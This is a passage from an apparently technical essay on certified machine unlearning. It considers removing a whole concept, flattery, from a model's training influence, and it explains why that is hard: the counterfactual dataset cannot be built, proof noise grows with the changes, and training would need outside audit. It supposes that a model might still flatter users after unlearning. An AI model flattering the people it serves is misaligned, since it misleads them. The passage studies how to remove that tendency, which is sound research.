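and the same with the two exchanged. It is the definition of certified unlearning with a concept in place of a list of examples, and it would rule out re-encoding along with everything else that flattery in the data could have taught. Nobody can yet construct the hypothetical dataset for a concept that runs through ordinary text. A diffuse concept would also change almost every example, and the noise in the known proofs grows with the number of changed examples or with the size of the weights. As with any certified unlearning, an outsider would have to audit the training run. Even then M₀ might flatter its users,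 because a model can learn that people like to hear praise from text that contains none.
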